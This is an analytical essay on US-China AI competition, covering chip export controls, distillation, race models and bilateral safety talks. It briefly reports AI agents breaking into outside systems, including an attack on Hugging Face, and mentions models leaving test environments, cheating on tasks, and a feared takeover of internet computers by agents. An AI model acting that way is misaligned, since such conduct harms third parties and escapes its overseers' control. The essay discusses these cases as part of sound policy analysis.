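Chinese developers can also learn from one another. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, any laboratory could run the model and train on its full output probabilities, which carry more information than text from Claude. An American company would therefore have to stop every Chinese developer that publishes weights from training on the American company's models, because one developer's success can benefit the rest. But a Chinese model can't pass on abilities it lacks, so this route helps the weaker laboratories catch up with the strongest Chinese one more than it helps the strongest catch up with the Americans.

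The effects of chip controls and restrictions on model access are hard to separate. Anthropic argues that people have mistaken the results of distillation for proof that chip controls don't work. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it wants both stronger controls and protection for its product, but it could be right. People could also make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of limiting distillation to chip controls. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation between August and October 2026, and the limit on rented chips took effect in November. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, supporters of each measure will be able to claim the credit.

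## Whether a larger American lead would make AI safer

The fifth premise is that slower progress abroad lowers the total risk from AI. Slowing Chinese developers lengthens the American lead, which could make AI safer in two ways. American companies could slow down and work on safety without a Chinese rival overtaking them, and governments and likely targets would have longer to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads. The first benefit appears only if American companies slow down. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, while Google kept releasing new models.

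### Room to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers need to study. Today's models show plenty of them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment.

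Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of the American lead, however, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided an accident, China could then dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. He supports limits on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

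Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at two to nine months, which is too short for a developer to spend even one extra year on safety without losing it. Anthropic is aiming for a longer lead. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of a paper the company published in May, the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if they acted quickly. In the paper, Anthropic says the present task is largely to avoid "squandering" the advantage. A company that slows down for safety uses up some of its advantage, so preserving the lead conflicts with using it for safety unless someone decides how much of it to keep.

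### A seven-month lead, spent and unspent

Suppose an American company could finish a model with a dangerous new ability in January, and a Chinese developer would match it in August.

| Policy | American model | Chinese model | Extra months of safety work | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company spends four months on safety | May | August | 4 | 3 months |
| The company spends none | January | August | 0 | 7 months |
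| Controls add three months, and the company spends none | January | November | 0 | 10 months |
| Controls add three months, and the company spends seven | August | November | 7 | 3 months |

The third policy produces the longest lead, but the American model is only as safe as it is under the second. Under the fourth, controls let the company do three more months of safety work than under the first and still finish three months before its rival.

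80,000 Hours cites a 16-fold American advantage in computing power and a 13-month Chinese lag due to that advantage alone. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the lag. By this rough conversion, controls would have to halve China's computing power to add about three months to the American lead.

The table assumes that an American delay would not delay the Chinese model. This is too pessimistic about slowing down, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If a four-month American delay also delayed the Chinese model by two months, that model would arrive in October, and the company would have a five-month lead instead of a three-month one. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive thinks it plausible that American companies could slow down together and still keep their lead because of this effect, but calls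 the idea speculation.

### Time for everyone else to prepare

A lead can also help when the leader doesn't slow down at all. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities spread as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and f describes how efficiently that money turns into performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so f rises over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

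This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again. A dangerous ability will therefore usually appear first at a company with a lot of computing power, then at smaller companies, and eventually among individuals. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the ability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the *critical period*. The policy researcher Helen Toner has called much the same thing an *adaptation buffer*.

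This period gives defenders time to repair software flaws and governments time to tighten controls on laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. So a lead has some value even if the company uses none of it for safety work. In the example, defenders would then have seven months, or ten if export controls add three.

If the company does slow down, the benefit to defenders depends on whether it delays the model's release or its training. If it finished the model in January and held back the release until May, but let selected defenders use it in the meantime, they would have the full seven months before the Chinese model arrived. If it started training four months later instead, nobody could use the model before May, and defenders would have only three months. However, only a delay in training postpones accidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

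Extra months help less in some fields than in others. In biology, for example, Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Developers also have to discover a dangerous ability before anyone can prepare for it, and they may miss it if they test carelessly. If a company publishes its model's weights, the critical period ends immediately.

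The paper offers a framework for thinking about the problem but does not estimate how long the critical period lasts. It suggests that no lead is permanent. Even if the leading companies all agreed to pause, the access effect would gradually let others build the same systems. A longer pause would need worldwide agreement and strict oversight of computing power.

### A mathematical model of the race

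Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the conflict between speed and caution into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and three quantities describe each team's position:

- its capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ;
- its safety precautions s, which it chooses between 0 (none) and 1 (complete);
- its enmity e towards the others, also between 0 and 1.

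The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses precautions s, the follower can let it win and expect (1 − e) × s. Or it can win by choosing precautions just below s − Δ, and expect about that much. It has no reason to cut its precautions as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

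s ≤ Δ / e

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.6 reduces that chance to 40%. The model therefore supports the case for a larger lead, provided the leader uses it to take more precautions.

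But halving the enmity to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the lead, so a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity makes AI no safer. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If export controls made such a reaction more likely, they could reduce safety by more than the extra months of lead improved it.

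Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. In the simplest case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best to choose precautions of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader does best to choose precautions equal to its lead, which averages one third. The chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds because teams in a close race find out that it is close and take fewer precautions. Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could have this effect, although they also help defenders plan.

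Extra teams also add to the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. This limits the value of the American lead over China, because how much the leader can slow down depends on its gap over the second-place team, and in late 2026 that team was usually another American company. Export controls on China do not widen that gap. They help if American companies slow down together, by agreement or by law, since the closest rival still moving at full speed would then be a Chinese developer. Amodei's plan includes such coordination, but he says some forms are legally difficult and need government support.

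Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. In the model, the race ends when one team wins. This matches the fear that a self-improving AI could leave all rivals behind, but so far followers have produced similar systems within months, and those systems can do harm too. Each team's capability is also fixed in the model, so teams can't learn from one another. Finally, the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, which is reasonable for losing control of an AI but not for a Chinese cyberattack on the United States.

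The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage to developers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that developers need some kinds of safety for a system to work in the real world. Customers won't keep using an agent that attacks strangers' computers, so companies have a reason to prevent such attacks even in a close race. They have less reason to look for faults that customers would never notice.

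### How large a lead is enough

In late 2026 the researcher Qian raised a different objection, that nobody says how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead it would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the unstated answer is that a larger lead is always better. In that case, people could always argue against regulating the speed of AI development by saying the United States must get ahead first.

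Her explanation is that people worry about more than test scores because they expect China to turn some other strength into faster progress later. She examines three of these supposed advantages in detail.

| Supposed advantage | Qian's evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Talent | Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. |
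| Electricity | China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. More power doesn't replace missing chips and memory. |
| Data | Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms don't readily share what they hold. Developers in both countries mostly train on the same, largely Western, internet. |

The talent figure is weaker than it looks because it tracks people who had already moved to the United States by 2019 and leaves out graduates who never left China. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. Still, a slowdown about as long as the American lead would give a Chinese company only a few months, which is too little time to turn a larger supply of graduates into a better model.

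On data, Qian also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that *post-training*, the later stages that teach a model particular skills, would use about 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. China's industry for producing specialised post-training data is still young. Distillation can fill part of that gap, since records of Claude's work are this kind of data. But a developer that depends on the leader's outputs is poorly placed to overtake it, which supports her view that a modest slowdown would not give China the lead.

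Qian is right that an undefined goal can always move, but a lead is still useful because defenders can use the extra months whether or not a politician has declared them sufficient. Her objection is more convincing as a prediction about Washington than as an argument against having a lead. Some people also think the present lead is large enough for certain purposes. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the lead already allows the United States to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi would go further. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger Western dominance.

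A government could also set the length of the delay in advance. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Two 90-day waits in a year would delay progress by at most about six months, and probably much less, because people and older models could keep working. The rule would apply whether or not anyone felt far enough ahead. Bauschard would add that a lead has to be defined in a specific area, since one country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories.

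### Whether American companies have spent their lead

The clearest example of a company giving up time for safety is Anthropic's decision to delay the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary.

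Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff from training and running models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few people can access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that it dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research may go ahead during the wait.

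Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. The actual slowdown was less than six weeks because small-scale research continued. Some of the work also protected the lead by guarding against theft of the model weights, which would let a rival catch up immediately.

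The American lead over China probably did not shrink, though. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that pauses while its American rivals continue loses ground to them, but the best American model remains as far ahead of the best Chinese one as before. Anthropic's delay is therefore evidence that a leading company will give up some of its own competitive position, but not that the United States will give up any of its lead over China.

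Anthropic's motives for the delay are open to question. The company raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Releasing a model late costs Anthropic sales, which makes the gesture more credible, but the company also benefits from a reputation for caution. Karpf (2026) had already argued in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company winning the race should not set the pace. Thezvi welcomes Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but says neither has fully kept it, partly to protect trade secrets.

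There is also no public measurement yet of what the six weeks achieved. Independent evaluators could provide one by testing the new model and its predecessor under the same conditions and comparing, for instance, how often each leaves its test environment.

Many American politicians and officials draw the opposite conclusion from the short lead. David Sacks said that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has rejected calls to slow down with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

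This argument is consistent if the only danger is that China wins. It can't also support the claim that a larger lead gives developers time to work on safety, because someone who thinks every month counts will never give one up. The essay series Situational Awareness tries to combine the two views by saying that every month of lead matters for safety too, since a healthy lead leaves room for mistakes during the most dangerous period. That would justify preserving the lead now and using it to slow down later. But the leader would have to recognise the dangerous period when it comes, and slow down just when its models are most valuable. American companies have weakened the promises to pause that were meant for that situation.

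### The leader's own models

Amodei's reasons for slowing down mostly concern American models. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development at American companies, including his. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

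Pilz and colleagues also conclude that the biggest users of computing power tend to reach dangerous abilities first. 80,000 Hours expects any problem with the most powerful American models to reach China about six months later. The first danger of accidents and loss of control therefore comes from the leader, and slowing a Chinese developer by three months would not prevent an accident in California.

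Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI will escape human control while assuming, when he writes about China, that it will obey whichever government owns it.

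Delaying the release of Chinese models helps limit misuse by third parties, even if no American company slows down. Published Chinese models run without a filter, so their release may give criminals full use of an ability for the first time.

The effect on safety also depends on how the United States widens its lead. Qian observes that people in Washington want to do it both by holding China back and by pushing American AI forward, including with AI that improves itself. In the example, the company would have a ten-month lead if controls delayed the Chinese model from August to November, or if it finished its own model in October instead of January. But if it finished in October, the dangerous ability would exist three months earlier, and the company would have had three months less to make it safe.

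## How controls affect safety work in China and cooperation

Controls that slow Chinese developers could make their models less safe. A developer short of chips may cut back on testing, or it may switch to Chinese chips, which the United States can neither withhold nor monitor. The Chinese government may also refuse to cooperate on safety with a country trying to hold Chinese companies back. The evidence is best for the switch to Chinese chips, while the effect on testing is mostly conjecture. Talks have continued so far, and Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, the day the American limit on rented chips took effect.

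### Whether scarce chips crowd out safety work

Safety work also uses computing power. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, uses 50 of them for safety, and loses 200 to new controls. If it cuts everything equally, 40 chips are left for safety. If it protects the training of its next model, it may cut nearly all the chips used for safety, because customers notice a weaker model sooner than they notice a skipped safety test.

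The effect of a chip shortage on safety work depends on the kind of work. Testing a finished model against known jailbreaks takes little compute, so a shortage can hardly explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro was still vulnerable to a jailbreak that was already public. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data takes more, since a developer may have to train several versions of a model to learn what it can remove without damaging useful skills. Filtering is also the safeguard that lasts longest once the weights are public. If the shortage harms Chinese safety work, it probably harms data filtering most.

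The investors and founders AFP interviewed for The Straits Times talked about training, data centres and products, and none of them mentioned testing. This is weak evidence that scarce computing power reduces safety work, because the article was about business. A developer could provide much better evidence by publishing the share of its computing power used for safety before and after a control took effect. If ByteDance keeps its promise to give its new safety team as much computing power as its frontier teams, scarcity doesn't have to reduce safety work, at least at a rich company.

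Comparisons between companies don't support a strong version of the claim either. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than the other Chinese open models in CAISI's assessment. xAI faces no export controls on the chips it buys for its American data centres, yet the Future of Life Institute graded its safety practices below Z.ai's. A good supply of chips evidently doesn't make a company careful, though Z.ai might have done better with more of them.

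Even if controls reduce testing, they also delay the model, and which effect matters more depends on the type of danger. For misuse, the delay probably matters more than some lost refusal training, because criminals can remove an open model's refusals anyway. For an agent that might escape during a company's internal tests, the lost safety work could matter more than the delay.

### The switch to Chinese chips

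Until recently, Chinese developers used domestic chips mainly to run finished models and preferred Nvidia's for training. Now Alibaba and reportedly DeepSeek are training their next leading models on Chinese chips, and Tencent expects Chinese laboratories to rely on these chips more. Shanghai investor Bob Chen told AFP that the American restrictions were "a huge boost" that had made everyone more determined to switch.

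The Chinese government also wants the switch and told companies to hold off buying the H200, so the controls are not the only cause. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote in September that the licensed chips still weren't moving. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there was "a paucity of orders" from China and that its chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Loosening the controls might therefore not restore China's dependence, though tightening them gives private companies that would rather buy from Nvidia a reason to go along with their government.

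As Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, the United States loses the ability to threaten to cut off their supply. It may also lose a way to verify any agreement between the two countries to limit the size of training runs. Each would want to know what the other's chips were doing, and one idea is to build a tamper-resistant recorder into every advanced chip. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the records could reveal that a run was happening without revealing what the model was learning. Washington could order Nvidia to install the recorders, but it has no such authority over Huawei.

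This advantage is already incomplete. If American chips provide two-thirds of China's computing power at the end of 2027, as 80,000 Hours expects, putting recorders in all of them would still leave a third of that computing power unmonitored. Chips already in China would have no recorder, and Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device designed in America. Any agreement would need Beijing's consent, and if Beijing consented, it could tell Huawei to install the device. Chinese self-reliance therefore mainly deprives the United States of the power to impose monitoring. Its effect on a voluntary agreement is speculative, since the two countries have no agreement to limit training.

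### Talks before November 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were already in force. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this to generalist diplomats and White House officials running the channel without institutions that understood frontier models and had authority over them.

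At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue. The Chinese government announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the US government had issued no matching statement when Asia Society wrote its analysis. Concordia AI described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic.

The talks became more specific on September 20, when Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip controls were not up for negotiation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session of the AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced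 that the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round in November. The White House gave a similar account but said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Talks while the controls tightened

November tested whether the talks could continue under new controls:

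- On 17 November, a day after Washington's announcement of the rule on rented chips made the news in Asia, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).
- On 19 November the rule took effect and the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.
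- From 18 to 20 November, military officers from both countries discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026)).
- On 23 and 24 November, officials held their first talks on farm trade under the new Board of Trade (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)).
- On 1 December the Commerce Ministry said that the limits on remote computing power were an attempt to suppress China's AI (HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* (2026)).

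*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News, gives 27 November as the date for the AI dialogue itself. A scheduled date doesn't show that the session took place, so it isn't evidence that the dialogue survived the new rule. The summit and the other talks show only that relations in general survived it.

Bessent reported the most specific result on AI, saying on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI conduct major military actions on its own. This agreement covers more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.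 That article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

In September, Beijing had also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the distillation allegations to contain Chinese developers (Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)). Xi's state visit went ahead later that month. Despite the November threat, China extended its suspension of some curbs on rare-earth exports until January, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

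Controls may encourage dialogue. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing needs good relations with Trump to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

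Controls have therefore not ended cooperation in 2026, but they may keep it shallow, because a government that believes its partner wants to hold it back will be slow to reveal how its own models fail. The AI dialogue is also at risk because it began as part of the trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls at about the same time. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

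Asia Society offers another explanation for the shallow talks. CAISI knows how to test models but cannot stop their release, while the American security agencies have more authority but less experience testing them. China has many agencies with a stake in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. These problems would remain even if Washington lifted every chip control. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, a reason unrelated to China.

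### American developers as seen from Beijing

Much of the argument about foreign AI also applies to American developers, who are the foreign ones from the perspective of Chinese officials. American companies build the most capable models, and in 2026 their agents broke into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington would convince Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

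The American government has also declined to impose binding rules on its developers. A June 2026 executive order invites them to let security agencies examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. China's binding rules mostly concern content, so neither government has done much to regulate the risk of losing control of AI.

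Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In the same article, He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, says the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the friction its chip rule has caused. The Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of "double standards" and bullying. China's safety framework counts the loss of supplies through foreign export controls as a risk of AI, so a Chinese official can regard the American controls as part of the safety problem.

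These are mostly official positions, published by state media. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, was more detached. He told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year but would not change America's choice to compete with China, and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions".

American officials can sound equally one-sided. Bessent said any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but hackers have also used Claude, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Chinese planners will probably compare that plan with the promise to keep humans in charge.

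The American and Chinese situations are not fully symmetrical. Hosted American models resist misuse better than most Chinese ones, and American companies disclosed several of their own incidents. China also has no advanced chips to withhold, but it does have minerals, and it has previously banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### Testing each other's models

The US and Chinese governments could agree on tests for dangerous abilities and exchange the results. Asia Society suggests starting with biological, nuclear and similar weapons, since neither government wants knowledge about them to reach others. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. It has also developed filters with Anthropic, and other developers can now use the methods behind them.

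Hacking would be a harder subject for cooperation. American agencies keep their new test for hacking ability secret because its thresholds could reveal what they know about cyber operations. They also accuse China of breaking into American infrastructure and stealing technology.

Access to models for testing is also unequal. CAISI can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it without permission, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve China, so a Chinese government laboratory would need the companies' permission to test their best models. Each country could test its own models instead, but each would then have to trust the other's results.

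The main objection is that a good test can also be a training tool. A test of hacking ability consists of realistic exercises and a way to check the answers, which is what a developer needs to teach a model to hack. Z.ai allegedly built such exercises before it released GLM-5.3. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the abilities to test and the scoring while keeping the exercises secret, but their results would be less comparable.

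### Reporting incidents

An incident channel needs less trust than sharing safety methods because it passes on only warnings. Bessent wants either government to be able to alert the other quickly to serious incidents involving its models. But officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

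People on the Chinese negotiating side have a more detailed agenda. They told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, that the countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The countries would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. According to the account, without such reports nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop.

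A government using the channel can only pass on what its companies tell it, and it may hesitate to reveal a flaw that the other side's hackers could use. It could also describe a deliberate intrusion as the work of a runaway agent. Logs from the agent would help to establish whether an intrusion was deliberate, but they might contain trade secrets or details of security holes.

### Sharing safety methods

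Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used testing software from UK AISI, which is a precedent for sharing tools.

Critics of safety exchanges with Chinese developers can fairly object that safety methods often improve capability. Training that stops an agent from cheating on its tasks also makes it more useful to both businesses and armies. A method that makes a model reliably follow instructions protects ordinary users, but it would also help a government that wants to use the model for surveillance.

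The risk of sharing safety methods varies greatly with the method. A checklist for isolating test computers would reveal almost nothing sensitive, and misconfigured tests contributed to incidents in both countries in 2026. Advice on removing pathogen data from training material would also add little to a model's power, although a list of the most dangerous papers would help a reader who wanted to cause harm. Detailed methods for training agents are the least suitable for sharing. American companies would also have to decide how much to share with firms they accuse of copying their models.

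Some exchanges could start below the national level. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation may be slow and that California could first build trust and a framework. A state can help developers agree on test procedures, but it can't share classified results or change the chip rules.

### Access to chips with conditions

Washington could also offer more computing power to Chinese developers that accept outside testing, publish a safety framework or delay the release of dangerous model weights. The current conditions on H200 sales mainly protect the American chip supply. A safety condition would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to do the safety work that American supporters of the controls say they neglect.

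The first difficulty is that permission to buy more H200s is a poor reward if Beijing discourages companies from buying them. Newer chips would be more attractive. In a Fox News interview reported by HeadTopics, Trump suggested that Nvidia might be allowed to sell its Blackwell chips in China after two or three years, when better ones exist. But Blackwell chips would add more to China's capabilities, including military ones, and the United States could not take them back if a company broke its promises.

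Rented chips suit such a bargain better than sold ones, because a data centre can cut off a customer. BIS already reviews licences case by case for data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold, so it could add a safety condition without changing the whole system. BIS would still need someone both governments trust to check compliance. Beijing might also forbid its companies to accept the condition, since it already denounces American limits on remote computing as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.
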